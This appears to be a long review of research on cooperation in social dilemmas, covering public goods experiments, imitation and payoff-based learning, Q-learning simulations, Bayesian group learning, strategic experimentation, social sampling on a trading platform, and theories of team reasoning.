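In an experiment by Fischbacher and Gächter, students became more pessimistic about each other because contributions fell, rather than the reverse. The 140 students played ten rounds in groups that changed every time, and earned a little money for guessing correctly what the others would give. A student's new guess was roughly a weighted average of what the others had just given (42%) and her own previous guess (57%). The researchers then simulated players who formed their guesses in this way but always gave exactly what they expected from the others, and contributions stayed almost level. When the simulated players instead gave less than they expected, as the students did, contributions fell much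 as they had in the experiment.

The students matched others more closely in play than in their tables. The researchers estimate that a student who expected the others to give one point more gave about 0.77 points more, while the average table implies only 0.43. This is one reason contributions fell more slowly than the tables alone would suggest.

Giving every simulated player the average table instead of a real student's table made little difference until the last few rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that free-riders speed up the decline but aren't necessary for it. The average table includes the free-riders' zeros, which weakens this test. But even without the 23% who free-rode, the average would rise by only about 0.55 points for each point the others gave, so the remaining students would still undercut each other.

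Incomplete matching doesn't by itself explain why people undercut each other less when the return is higher. In the experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas, the steep fall at m = 0.3 is almost exactly what would happen if people matched 90% of the previous average, but the slight fall at m = 0.75 would require them to match more than 99%.

### Copying choices in proportion to their popularity

In Pereda's herding model, players don't undercut each other at all. Each player has 10 units per round and gives 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. She doesn't know how likely a member of the group is to give each amount, so she starts with a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution from two possible outcomes to any number. It works like six tallies, one for each amount. After a round, she adds the number of people who gave each amount to its tally. She then chooses her next contribution at random,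 giving amount x with probability

(cₓ + αₓ) / (n + α₀),

where cₓ is the number of contributions of x among the n she has seen, αₓ is her starting tally for x, and α₀ is the sum of her six starting tallies.

In one version of the model, the starting tallies reflect what people gave in a real experiment and add up to 1. The tally for giving everything is 0.11. If 20 of 100 players give everything in the first round, each player's probability of giving everything in the second is 20.11/101, or 19.9%. All her starting tallies together count only as much as one observed contribution, so in effect she copies a randomly chosen contribution from those she has seen.

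With 100 players who all followed this rule, contributions settled around half of the endowment in 49% of Pereda's simulations, and did so with more spread in another 36%. When 6% of the players always gave nothing and 5% always gave everything, most players ended up giving all or nothing in 86% of simulations. Others copy these fixed players, who never copy anyone, so some players always make the two extreme choices while moderate choices can die out. Contributions became similarly polarised in two experiments in which 100 people saw the full distribution of contributions after each round.

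The average contribution does not tend to fall in this model. The starting tallies imply an average of about 4.5 units, and so do the fixed members, since five of every eleven give 10 units and six give nothing. Players who copy a contribution at random preserve this average, apart from chance variation, whereas players who give slightly less than the average lower it every round.

The model failed with 1,000 players. In most simulations of that size, behaviour stayed close to the starting distribution, with far fewer players at the extremes. Chance matters less in a large group. For example, if each player gives everything with probability 20%, the actual share typically varies by about four percentage points among 100 players but by only 1.3 among 1,000. Yet the 1,000 people in the only experiment of that size behaved much like the groups of 100. Pereda suggests that people may be unable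 to process information about so many others. One experiment cannot settle the matter, and the model's success with 100 players is less convincing because Pereda took both the starting tallies and the shares of fixed members from the same set of experiments.

Payoffs don't enter the rule either, so it predicts the same contributions at m = 0.3 as at m = 0.75. It can't explain the difference that Isaac, Walker and Thomas found, or any other response to the return.

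People seem to copy each other often. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which imitation could account for about 62% of people's strategic choices. They also cite evidence that people often respond to what others do rather than what they earn, which is usually harder to see.

A player can also combine the two kinds of information. Szolnoki, Wang and Perc (2012), in *Wisdom of groups promotes cooperation in evolutionary social dilemmas*, simulated players on a grid who tended to copy neighbours with higher payoffs, but changed their behaviour less readily when most neighbours already behaved as they did. This reluctance helped cooperation survive at higher temptations to defect. It applied equally to cooperators and defectors, but it slowed the spread of defection into clusters of cooperators,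 who earn most when surrounded by each other.

### Learning from one's own payoffs

A player who ignores what the others do can still learn from her own earnings. She tries a contribution, sees what she earns, and moves towards whatever has paid more. In a public goods game, this should eventually lead her to free-ride, but because her earnings also depend on what the others contribute, she may not notice that she loses money by contributing.

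In the four-person game with 20 points each and m = 0.4, suppose a player gives 10 points in one round and the others give 20 in total, so she earns 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 22. In the next round she gives 15 and the others give 40, so she earns 5 + 0.4 × 55 = 27. She earned more only because the others gave 20 more points, which brought her 8. Giving 5 more points herself reduced her earnings by 3, although it looks as though it raised them.

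Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, measure how easily a player can learn in this way. Her own choice can change her payoff by at most 1 − m per point of endowment, and the choices of the others can change it by m(N − 1). Her influence is the share of the whole range that she controls:

influence = (1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m(N − 1)].

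In groups of four, this is 44% at m = 0.3, 33% at m = 0.4 and 10% at m = 0.75. Players should therefore learn to free-ride fastest in small groups with a low return. This explains why contributions fell so much more at the lower return in Isaac, Walker and Thomas's experiment.

Burton-Chellew and West first tested the idea on 216 people who didn't know they were playing a game with others. In each of 16 rounds, they could put up to 20 coins into a "black box" and saw only how many came out. In groups of three with m = 0.4, where a player's influence was 43%, contributions fell from 46% to 15%. In groups of 12 with the same return and groups of three with m = 0.8, influence was only about a tenth and contributions ended just over 50%, so people had apparently learned nothing on average.

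They then analysed 237 ordinary public goods games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants. Contributions started at 49% on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round, and faster where players had more influence. Influence mattered less when participants could see what the other members earned, because they didn't need trial and error to learn that members who give less earn more in any given round. In ten games with m above 1, where giving everything is best for the player as well as the group, contributions started at about 66% and moved towards full contribution faster when players had more influence.

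The theories based on concern for others that Burton-Chellew and West tested explained these differences less well. But they assumed that the share of conditional cooperators is the same at every group size and return. If people match each other more fully when contributing does more good, conditional cooperation could also produce a slower decline at higher returns. *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (Burton-Chellew, Nax and West, 2015) had earlier avoided this problem by looking at individual choices, and reported that a rule of trying to raise one's own income fits them best.

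Learning from payoffs can't be the whole explanation. Fischbacher and Gächter point out that in Andreoni's 1988 experiment, people started cooperating again when the game restarted. Players who had learned that contributing costs them money had no reason to forget it, but a conditional cooperator might take a restart as a reason to expect more from the others.

### When simulated learners cooperate

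Q-learning is a standard way to program a computer to learn from rewards. The learner keeps a number, called a Q-value, for each action in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest value and occasionally tries another at random. After each round it revises the value of the action it took:

new value = (1 − learning rate) × old value + learning rate × (payoff + discount × best value in the next situation).

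A learner with a low learning rate gives more weight to its past experience. A higher discount factor gives more weight to later rewards, so the learner can discover that an action with a good immediate payoff leads to a bad situation.

In *Analysing public goods games using reinforcement learning*, Tamura and Morita (2024) had groups of such learners play a public goods game in which each either contributed or did not. Each learner knew its own last action and the share of the others who had contributed, and a neural network estimated the values. The learners played 30 games of 20 rounds, of which the first ten were practice. Cooperation rose with both group size and m, as it has in some experiments with people, but levelled off at about 50%. With m between 0.4 and 0.7, it reached 45% in groups of 12 to 20. It was still about 50% in groups of 1,000.

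With 20 players and m = 0.5, not contributing gains a learner 0.5 per round, while the others' choices can change its payoff by 9.5. The two actions have nearly the same estimated value, so small errors in learning determine which one looks better, and the learner contributes about half of the time without having discovered a way to cooperate. The model also cannot produce cooperation well above half. Tamura and Morita note that people in groups of 40 have contributed more than half, and suggest that social norms may play a part.

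Q-learners can cooperate for better reasons when there are only two. According to Zheng and colleagues, they cooperate most in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when they retain past experience and give weight to the future. They come to repeat their last move after a good result and change it after a bad one, a strategy called Pavlov. If both use it, a single accidental defection leads to one round of mutual defection, after which both return to cooperating.

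*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that a Q-learner playing against itself can reach this strategy from suitable starting values. At one stage, both players cooperate in one round and defect in the next. The estimated value of defecting after mutual cooperation then falls, because mutual defection follows. Once it drops below the value of continuing to cooperate, the players stop defecting. If the starting values don't meet the proof's conditions, this may never happen.

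More information about others can make such learning harder. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, placed 2,500 learners on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with 1 to 12 neighbours and could see how many had cooperated. Cooperation was highest with three neighbours. With one neighbour, learners almost always defected. With 12, they had to learn how to respond to 13 possible numbers of cooperators, never settled on a stable rule, and typically returned to defecting after a single round of cooperation. Learners were also more likely to favour cooperation when more neighbours had cooperated, so something like conditional cooperation can develop in players who pursue only their own rewards.

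Tamura and Morita found that cooperation rose with group size, while Ku and colleagues found that it fell once learners had more than a few neighbours. A likely reason for the difference is that Ku and colleagues average each learner's payoff over its neighbours, so additional neighbours don't make the cost of cooperating harder to detect. In the public goods game with a fixed m, each new member adds variation that makes this cost harder to detect.

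### Where the rules come from

According to the social heuristics hypothesis, which the psychologist David Rand and colleagues developed in the 2010s, people bring habits from daily life into laboratory social dilemmas. Most everyday dealings are with colleagues, neighbours and friends, who can later return a favour or refuse one. Cooperating usually benefits people in such relationships, so it becomes automatic. Someone who enters an anonymous single-round game cooperates out of habit, unless she stops to think and realises that nobody can reward or punish her. Researchers have tested this prediction by making people decide under time pressure.

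The hypothesis also predicts that changing people's recent experience will change how they treat strangers. Alexander Peysakhovich and Rand tested this in 2016 by having people first play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which cooperation was either easy or hard to sustain. People for whom it had been easy were then more cooperative and trusting in other games, including single-round ones.

Callaway, Griffiths and Karreskog Rehbinder (2023), in *Rational Heuristics for One-Shot Games*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. A person chooses the heuristic h that maximises

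average payoff from using h − mental cost of using h,

where the average covers all the games and opponents she usually meets. A heuristic can therefore be worth using even if it sometimes leads to a bad choice, as long as avoiding these mistakes would take more effort than it is worth.

One rule of thumb is to aim for the outcome that is best for both players, judged by the lower of their two payoffs. Another is to choose the action with the highest guaranteed payoff. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma both players get 7 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 9 and the cooperator gets 0. The first rule leads to cooperation, because the lower payoff is 7 when both cooperate and at most 4 otherwise. The second leads to defection, which guarantees at least 4. Someone who has mostly played games in which both players want the same thing will use the first rule and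 cooperate, possibly without noticing that defecting would give her a higher payoff.

Callaway and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and planned analyses published in advance. They recruited 600 people online, who each played 50 different games with changing partners. For half of the participants, outcomes that were good for one player were usually good for the other. For the rest, one player's gain was usually the other's loss. Four of the games, all after the first 30, were the same for everyone.

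One of these was a prisoner's dilemma with an additional option that was never worth choosing. Mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points and mutual defection gave each 3. If only one player defected, the defector got 9 and the cooperator got 2. Of the 300 people used to common interests, 160 cooperated, compared with 103 of the 300 used to opposed interests. The first group also earned more on average, 5.5 points against 4.0, even though each of its cooperators would have earned one more point by defecting against the same partner.

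The researchers then fitted their model to the first 30 games and used it to predict choices in 16 later ones. They assumed that mental costs were the same in both groups, so any difference in predicted behaviour had to come from the games people had played. The model identified the most common choice in 88% of cases, compared with 80% for a standard model in which people reason a few steps about what their opponent will do.

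Experience with common interests could instead have made people care more about their partners. Callaway and colleagues therefore added concern for others to the standard model and let it differ between the groups. The change improved its predictions for people used to common interests, but most versions of the heuristics model still did better. For people used to opposed interests, the heuristics model had no clear advantage over the standard one.

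More than a third of the people who were used to games with opposed interests still cooperated, after at least 30 games in which looking for a good joint outcome had seldom helped them. They may have brought a stronger habit of cooperation from outside the experiment, or cared what their partners earned.

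## How simple individual rules can make a group learn like a Bayesian

If people combine each other's opinions in the right way, they may reach the conclusion that one careful person would draw from all the group's evidence, even though no member has seen all of it. But when gathering evidence takes effort, each member would rather leave it to the others.

### Turning a correct first step into a habit

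Suppose several people each have private evidence about a question, such as whether a plot of land holds enough ore to mine, and repeatedly tell each other how confident they are. The first reports are easy to interpret because each reflects only the speaker's own evidence. The second round is much harder to interpret because everyone has now listened to others, so a listener would have to work out whom each speaker heard and how much of the new report repeats old evidence.

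*Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions* (Rahimian and Jadbabaie, 2016) models people who skip this work. Each member applies Bayes' rule correctly to the first round of reports, then repeats that calculation in every later round, as if each report were still based only on private evidence. Rahimian and Jadbabaie compare this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between slow, deliberate thinking, which members use to work out the calculation, and fast, automatic thinking, which they use to repeat it.

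When there are two possible answers and members initially consider them equally likely, the rule is to multiply. The new probability of "yes" is

(product of all the reported probabilities of "yes") / (that product + the product of all the reported probabilities of "no").

Suppose three members who all hear each other start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. After one round, each arrives at

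(0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.252 / 0.300 = 0.84.

This is what a person with all three pieces of evidence should believe, so the members should stop here. Instead they multiply again, using three reports of 0.84, and reach 0.99. After one more round they are practically certain, although the answer is "no" in 16% of such cases. They have learned nothing new since the first round, but have now counted each piece of evidence nine times.

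Rahimian and Jadbabaie prove that groups like this typically become certain of a single answer. If every member hears, and is heard by, the same number of others, the group settles on the answer that the combined evidence favours, and its only mistake is overconfidence. In other groups, well-connected members have too much influence. Suppose four people each think "yes" is 60% likely and talk only to a fifth, who thinks it is 20% likely. Their combined evidence makes "yes" 56% likely. But the four adopt some of the fifth person's doubts, and when she hears those doubts back from them, she counts them as four independent opinions. After three rounds, all five think the chance of "yes" is about 1% or less.

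People may also report a best estimate, such as tonnes of ore, rather than a probability. In the statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, each person repeatedly replaces her estimate with a weighted average of her own and those she hears. Rahimian and Jadbabaie show that the habit they study leads to DeGroot averaging under fairly restrictive conditions, including that members have no prior opinion. The group then agrees on a value between its lowest and highest initial estimates.

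That value makes the best use of everyone's observations only if the network is balanced. When members have equally many observations of the same quality, this means that each must hear, and be heard by, the same number of people. If nine people talk only to a tenth, and everyone gives equal weight to her own estimate and each one she hears, the tenth person's observation ends up with 36% of the weight instead of 10%. Kahneman recommends avoiding such problems by collecting people's judgments privately before they discuss them. In the three-person example, this would mean stopping at 0.84.

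The members of these groups have no conflict of interest. They all want the right answer, they lose nothing by reporting honestly, and no member's payoff depends on what the others choose. The model can therefore explain how a group pools its knowledge or becomes overconfident, but not why anyone would cooperate in a social dilemma.

### When gathering information is a social dilemma

In Rahimian and Jadbabaie's model, the group starts with its evidence. Outside the model, somebody often has to risk a loss to get it. A farmer who tries a new crop may lose a harvest, while the neighbours learn from the result without taking that risk.

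Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, analysed this problem as a game in which each player repeatedly chooses between a safe option with a known average payoff and a risky one that may be better or worse. The risky option is equally good for everyone, and all players see each other's results. Information is therefore a public good, and players are tempted to free-ride by letting others explore. Bolton and Harris also identified an encouragement effect that works against free-riding. A player may explore more now because good results would lead the others to explore, which would give her more information.

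Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019) set out the calculation behind the free-riding in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*. Suppose trying the risky option for a moment costs a player c in lost earnings, and the information it produces is worth b to each of the N players. The group gains from the trial if Nb > c, but the player gains only if b > c. If c/N < b < c, nobody explores, although everyone would be better off if they all did. The ratio b/c therefore corresponds to m, the return on each point contributed to a public goods game.

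In their example with five players, the safe option pays 1 per period. The risky option pays 1.6 on average if it is good and 0.3 if it is bad. As disappointing results come in, the players become less confident that the risky option is good and eventually stop trying it.

| Who decides | Probability at which exploration stops |
|---|---|
| Five players doing what is best for the group | 27% |
| Five self-interested players | 40% |
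| One player alone | 45% |

Self-interested players also put only part of their effort into exploring once the probability drops below 53%. They explore a little further than a lone player would, but stop well before the point that would be best for the group.

This prediction assumes that players respond only to how promising the risky option looks. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, found that under this assumption exploration is inefficiently low in every equilibrium when a single success proves that the risky option is good. If players can also respond to each other's past behaviour, they can threaten to stop exploring as soon as anyone free-rides. Hörner and colleagues proved that this threat can make exploration fully efficient if results arrive as a steady, noisy stream and players can revise their choices often enough. When a single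 success is proof, the threat doesn't get players to explore past the point where a lone player would stop, because after a success everyone wants the risky option and nobody would carry out the threat.

Hiding players' payoffs from each other can also help. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) considers players who see each other's choices but not what those choices earned. In equilibrium, they always explore more than players who also see each other's payoffs. If they don't randomise, they explore at least as much as is best for the group, and possibly more.

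### How much people explore in the laboratory

In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) tested the game with pairs and groups of three. In some groups, the risky option was equally good for all members, so they could learn from each other. In others, its quality was independent for each member, so a partner's results were useless. Before a success, pairs who could learn from each other explored 59% of the time, compared with 82% for pairs who could not. In groups of three, the figures were 54% and 84%.

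Free-riding doesn't explain all of this gap, because people who see more unsuccessful trials should give up sooner. Hoelzemann and Klein therefore looked at moments when the risky option was still promising enough for a lone player to continue, but theory predicts that some group members will leave the exploring to others. At these moments, players who could learn from each other explored 51% of the time, compared with 78% for players who could not. Those who could learn from each other often took turns exploring, and earned more because they shared information. But they also explored less at the start, when exploring was the best choice even for a selfish player, so their free-riding was not limited to the moments theory predicts. An earlier paper, *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2016), also found too little exploration and signs that players were counting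 on each other's results.

People may explore much more when they share the rewards as well as the information. In *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* (Brütt, 2025), 384 students worked in changing pairs on projects that might or might not be good. A breakthrough by either partner paid both. The best first-stage investment for the pair was 100% of their budget. In theory, selfish partners on a joint project would invest 34% in that stage if they couldn't see each other's investments, and only 10% if they could. A partner who sees a large investment produce nothing will lose confidence in the project and invest less later, so each partner has a reason to hold back.

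The students largely overcame the temptation to free-ride, and invested more when their partner could see it. They lost confidence after failures and expected their partners to do the same, so misunderstanding the evidence doesn't explain the result. Brütt concludes that they were leading by example and setting a norm of high investment. This is closer to conditional cooperation than to distributed learning.

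### Considering what is popular and rejecting what did badly

Krafft, Shmueli and colleagues propose in *Bayesian collective learning emerges from heuristic social learning* (2021) that a group can explore well if its members follow a simple rule called social sampling. A member picks an option to consider, with probability proportional to its current popularity. She then looks at the option's latest result and either accepts the option or rejects it and picks again.

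Let η* be the probability that the best option gives a good result in any one period. A member accepts an option with probability η* if its latest result was good and 1 − η* if it was bad. The overall probability that she chooses option j is therefore

(popularity of j × acceptance probability of j) / (the sum of the same product over all options).

Suppose 60% of a large group currently use option A and 40% use B, with η* = 0.8. A has just had a good result and B a bad one. A's new share is

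(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.48 / 0.56, or about 86%,

and B's is 14%. On average a member considers fewer than two options before accepting one.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with popularity as the prior probability that an option is the best and the acceptance probability as the strength of the new evidence. Krafft and colleagues prove that the match is exact in an infinitely large group if one option is better than the rest and the others give good and bad results equally often. The share of members using an option then equals the probability that it is the best, given every result so far. If A next has a bad result and B a good one, the shares return to 60% and 40% because the two periods' results cancel out. Members don't need to remember earlier results, because the group's current choices already reflect them.

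Social sampling also avoids the double-counting in Rahimian and Jadbabaie's groups, whose members multiply together opinions that already contain the same evidence. A social sampler takes one option from the crowd and checks it against one new result, so each result is counted only once in the group's shares. In a small group, however, chance can distort the shares, and an option that loses its last user can return only if someone tries it without copying.

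### Evidence from traders and laboratory groups

Krafft and colleagues tested the rule on eToro, an online trading platform where users can automatically copy another user's trades. Their data covered about a year from July 2011 and contained 57,455 users and 3.6 million observations, one for each user on each active day. They counted a trader's day as a good result if that day's trades made money, and measured popularity by the number of people copying the trader.

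Under social sampling, a good day should attract many new followers to a popular trader but few to an unknown one, because few people consider the unknown trader at all. This is what happened. A statistical model that let popularity and performance reinforce each other explained 37% of the variation in new followers, while one that treated their effects as separate explained 27%. Traders' returns over the past 30 days explained less than 1%.

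The evidence that users pooled information like a Bayesian is much weaker. Across all traders, popularity had a correlation of only 0.03 with the probability, given past results, that a trader was among the best. Among traders with at least one follower, the correlation was 0.17, or 0.43 when the researchers used logarithms to reduce the effect of extreme values. The best-fitting value of η* was 0.51, so a good day made a trader only about 4% more likely to be accepted than a bad day. In simulations with the same trading data, groups using higher values of η* earned more, so the users learned more slowly than they could have. The site also let users sort traders by popularity, which may have encouraged them to behave as the model predicts.

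*Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation* (Hardy, Krafft and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with more control over what people saw. In the first, 600 people classified imaginary gemstones in three separate chains of ten generations, with 20 people per generation. Each participant saw four new test results and the answers of a random person from the previous generation, and could ask to see another person's answers as often as they liked. A test was positive with probability 0.6 if a classification was true and 0.3 if it was false.

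The popularity of a classification correlated with the latest test results (0.88) and, less strongly, with all the evidence since the first generation (0.60). The older evidence helped to predict popularity even after the researchers accounted for the latest results, so some information had passed down the chain. But people chose to see someone else's answers in only 19% of trials. A model that assumed this much social sampling fitted slightly better than one in which everyone ignored the previous generation, with a mean squared error of 0.018 rather than 0.021.

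In the second experiment, 1,000 people designed spaceships from parts that were either reliable or prone to fail. Each person's only information about the parts was one design from the previous generation and how its parts had performed. Social sampling predicted the popularity of parts better than simple copying or a cruder version of sampling in four of five conditions, but simple copying predicted it much better in the fifth, where the evidence was strongest. The correlation between popularity and total evidence ranged from 0.16 to 0.65 and tended to be lower with small generations and weak evidence. Hardy and colleagues argue that a group can accumulate knowledge if enough members combine others' choices with new evidence and respond to both probabilistically, though they don't regard social sampling as a definitive account of what people do.

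### Does social sampling solve the dilemma?

Krafft and colleagues argue that social sampling comes close to the best balance between exploring and using what the group already knows. They base this on its similarity to Thompson sampling, a 1933 method in which a single learner chooses each option with the probability that it is the best. Thompson sampling works well when the learner sees results only from the options she chooses, because she tries the ones she is unsure about often enough to learn about them.

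In Krafft and colleagues' model, however, every option produces a visible result in every period, whether or not anyone chooses it. The same is true on eToro, where traders keep trading even if nobody copies them. Choosing a less promising option therefore lowers a person's expected earnings without giving the group any new information. Because nobody has to give up earnings to produce information, the model leaves out the free-riding problem that Bolton and Harris studied.

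A member can therefore gain by abandoning the rule. Suppose 86% of the group now use A, which is also the probability that A is the best option. The best option gives a good result 80% of the time and the other 50%. If the member simply takes A, her chance of a good result next time is

0.86 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.5, or about 76%.

If she instead chooses in proportion to popularity, she sometimes picks B, and her chance falls to about 73%. In a large group, her switch to A barely changes the shares that others see.

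But if everyone always takes the most popular option, A's share goes to 100% and stays there. The group no longer has a record of how uncertain it was, and later results can't bring B back. Its members get good results about 76% of the time on average, because there is a 14% chance that the group has settled on the wrong option. A group that keeps sampling starts at 73% but approaches 80% as it learns. Social sampling therefore creates a small social dilemma, because each member gains by taking the most popular option but all eventually do worse if everyone does. The dilemma would disappear if members could consult a full record of past results instead of relying on popularity.

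Hardy and colleagues also note that groups can stop accumulating information when members always choose whatever looks best. They expect people to sample less when large sums are at stake or feedback is consistent. Selfish players have more reason or opportunity to find the better choice under these conditions.

Social sampling might still help when information does depend on people's choices. In the example, 14% of the group would keep using B and producing results for everyone, even though each could expect to do better with A. They would explore more than self-interested players because they follow a habit rather than maximise their payoffs. Neither set of researchers tested whether people would keep doing this if it lowered their own payoffs. Hardy and colleagues' spaceship experiment came closest, since participants saw how a part performed only if the design they were shown included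 it. But they earned a fixed $1.80, so they lost no money by trying a doubtful part.

Social sampling would undermine cooperation in an ordinary public goods game, where free-riders earn more than contributors. Players in Pereda's herding model follow others and ignore payoffs. If they also checked how much each choice had recently earned, and counted free-riders' earnings as a good result and contributors' as a bad one, then with η* = 0.8 the share of contributors would fall from 50% to 20% after one round and 6% after two.

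## Asking what we should do: team reasoning and group-cooperation heuristics

In all the explanations so far, each player works out what she herself should do, whether she plans ahead, projects her own choice onto others or follows a habit. From the 1990s on, the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach argued that people sometimes ask "what should we do?" instead. In team reasoning, as this is called, a person looks for the combination of actions that would be best for the group, then does her part in it. Each member still decides alone, and she doesn't need to treat her own choice as evidence of what others will do.

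### Why kindness is not enough

The simplest case for team reasoning comes from Hi-Lo, a game with no conflict of interest. Two players each choose High or Low without communicating. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, report an experiment in which 54 of 56 Dutch students chose High. The result was the same whether High was worth ten times as much as Low or only a ninth more.

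Standard game theory can't explain this. Each player does best by matching the choice she expects from the other, so both choosing High and both choosing Low are Nash equilibria. To predict the other's choice, a player has to know what the other expects of her, which depends on what the other thinks she expects, and so on without end.

She could try to escape by treating the other's two choices as equally likely. High is then worth 1 on average and Low 0.5. But Gold and Colman (2018) point out in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that a rational partner would foresee this and choose High, which contradicts the assumption that the two choices are equally likely. A player who doesn't look that far ahead chooses High and does well. Gold and Sugden accept that most theories of imperfect rationality predict High, but find it unsatisfactory to need imperfect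 reasoning to explain behaviour in such a simple game.

Caring about the other player doesn't help either. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, consider a player who gives 60% weight to her own payoff and 40% to her partner's. Because both players always earn the same in Hi-Lo, her weighted payoffs are still 2, 1 and 0, as they would be with any other split. A team reasoner instead compares the four combinations of choices, sees that High for both is best, and chooses High.

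The same problem can arise in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = −2, and both players value each other's earnings as much as their own, so that each wants the pair's average payoff to be as high as possible. The averages are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 2 |

Defection is no longer dominant, but it is still the best reply to defection. Two perfectly kind players who expect each other to defect will therefore both defect and get 2 each. Kindness has turned the dilemma into a coordination problem much like Hi-Lo, which team reasoning solves.

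Some social dilemmas don't leave this gap. In the four-person public goods game with m = 0.4, a player who values everybody's earnings equally and a player who asks what is best for the group both contribute everything, whatever the others do. High contributions in that game therefore don't distinguish between the two.

### When only some players reason as a team

Bacharach thought that whether people reason as a team depends on how they see the game, not on a choice. A player sees it either as a problem "for me" or as a problem "for us", much as people see a well-known drawing as either a duck or a rabbit. He called these ways of seeing a problem frames.

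Karpus and Gold (2016) write in *Team Reasoning* that Bacharach thought players were more likely to adopt the "us" frame when a game has an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other outcome, as both Hi-Lo and the prisoner's dilemma do. He thought they were less likely to adopt it when a player could gain by double-crossing a partner who does her part, which of the two games is possible only in the prisoner's dilemma. This would explain why almost everyone chooses High in Hi-Lo but many people defect in a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

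A team reasoner in a prisoner's dilemma must therefore allow for a partner who doesn't think as she does. Let w be the probability that any given player sees the game as a problem for the pair. Those who don't will defect. If those who do all cooperate, both players cooperate with probability w², exactly one does with probability 2w(1 − w), and neither does with probability (1 − w)². With the payoffs above, the pair's average payoff is

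3w² + 1 × 2w(1 − w) + 2(1 − w)² = 3w² − 2w + 2.

If team reasoners defect instead, the average is 2. Cooperating is better for the pair when 3w² > 2w, that is, when w is above 2/3.

A team reasoner who follows this rule may do badly herself. When she cooperates, she expects a payoff of 3w − 2(1 − w), while a self-interested player expects 4w + 2(1 − w) if team reasoners cooperate.

| w | Pair's average if team reasoners cooperate | What a team reasoner expects | What an individual reasoner expects |
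|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.80 | 2.32 | 2.00 | 3.60 |
| 0.90 | 2.63 | 2.50 | 3.80 |

She could guarantee herself at least 2 by defecting. When w is between 2/3 and 0.8, she cooperates under Bacharach's rule even though she expects less than 2 from doing so, and all of the pair's gain goes to partners who exploit her.

With other payoffs the sacrifice can be greater. If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the average payoff is 2.5 when only one player cooperates and 1 when neither does. As Gold and Colman note, a team reasoner then cooperates even if she is certain that her partner will defect. The same is true in the public goods game with m = 0.4, where a team reasoner of Bacharach's kind would contribute everything in every round however little the others gave. Hardly anyone does this, so Bacharach's theory can fit how people play only if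 they stop seeing the group as "us" when others give little.

### Sugden's demand for assurance

Sugden thinks of team reasoning as cooperation for mutual advantage. A member does her part only if she has reason to believe the others will do theirs. Gold and Sugden compare this to an international treaty that takes effect once enough countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies early has made a commitment, but it doesn't have to act until enough others have joined. The assurance could come from public promises or from experience. For example, people who find that strangers usually give them directions have some reason to think others accept this practice of mutual help, and may decide to take part in it.

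In the prisoner's dilemma above, Sugden's team reasoner wouldn't cooperate at w = 0.7. Gold and Colman suggest that, in Bacharach's model, she needs w to be 1. This requirement protects her from exploitation and fits conditional cooperation well, since people who see others free-riding lose their assurance and stop contributing. But it makes cooperation between strangers in a single round harder to explain. They have no shared history and have made no promises, so any assurance must come from their experience with other people.

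In later work, Sugden gives up part of the original case for team reasoning. He counts a practice as mutually beneficial if everyone does better than they could guarantee alone. Choosing Low together in Hi-Lo can pass this test, so this version of team reasoning no longer explains why nearly everyone chooses High.

### Forecasting what a coalition would earn

In *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Capraro (2013) also assumes that people consider the group's best plan, but they judge it by what they expect to earn themselves. Each player forecasts her payoff if everyone plays selfishly and her payoff if the players form a coalition that some members might desert. The higher forecast then sets a minimum for what both players should get.

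Take a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of $0.20, $0.15, $0.05 and $0. Selfish play gives each player $0.05. In a coalition each would get $0.15, but each could gain another $0.05 by deserting. If the other deserts too, they both end up with $0.05, so a deserter risks losing $0.10. Capraro takes the probability of desertion to be

incentive / (incentive + risk) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10) = 1/3.

The coalition forecast is therefore 2/3 × 0.15 + 1/3 × 0 = $0.10, which is better than $0.05. The players now consider only strategies that give both of them at least $0.10 on average. If both cooperate with probability p, each expects 0.05 + 0.10p, so p must be at least one half. Each player still prefers to defect as often as this restriction allows, so both cooperate with probability one half. Capraro calls this a cooperative equilibrium. In two experiments with these payoffs, 58% and 65% of people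 cooperated.

With no parameters fitted to the data, the model correctly predicts that cooperation rises with the return in a public goods game. In one experiment it predicted contributions of about two-thirds of the endowment, and people contributed 50% on average, with 60% the most common choice. The model also predicted behaviour well in the traveller's dilemma, in which two people each claim between 180 and 300, both receive the lower claim, and the lower claimant takes a bonus from the other. When the bonus was small, the model predicted claims of 296 or 297, and about 80% of people claimed between 290 and 300. When the bonus was large, it predicted claims of 180, and about 80% of people claimed that amount.

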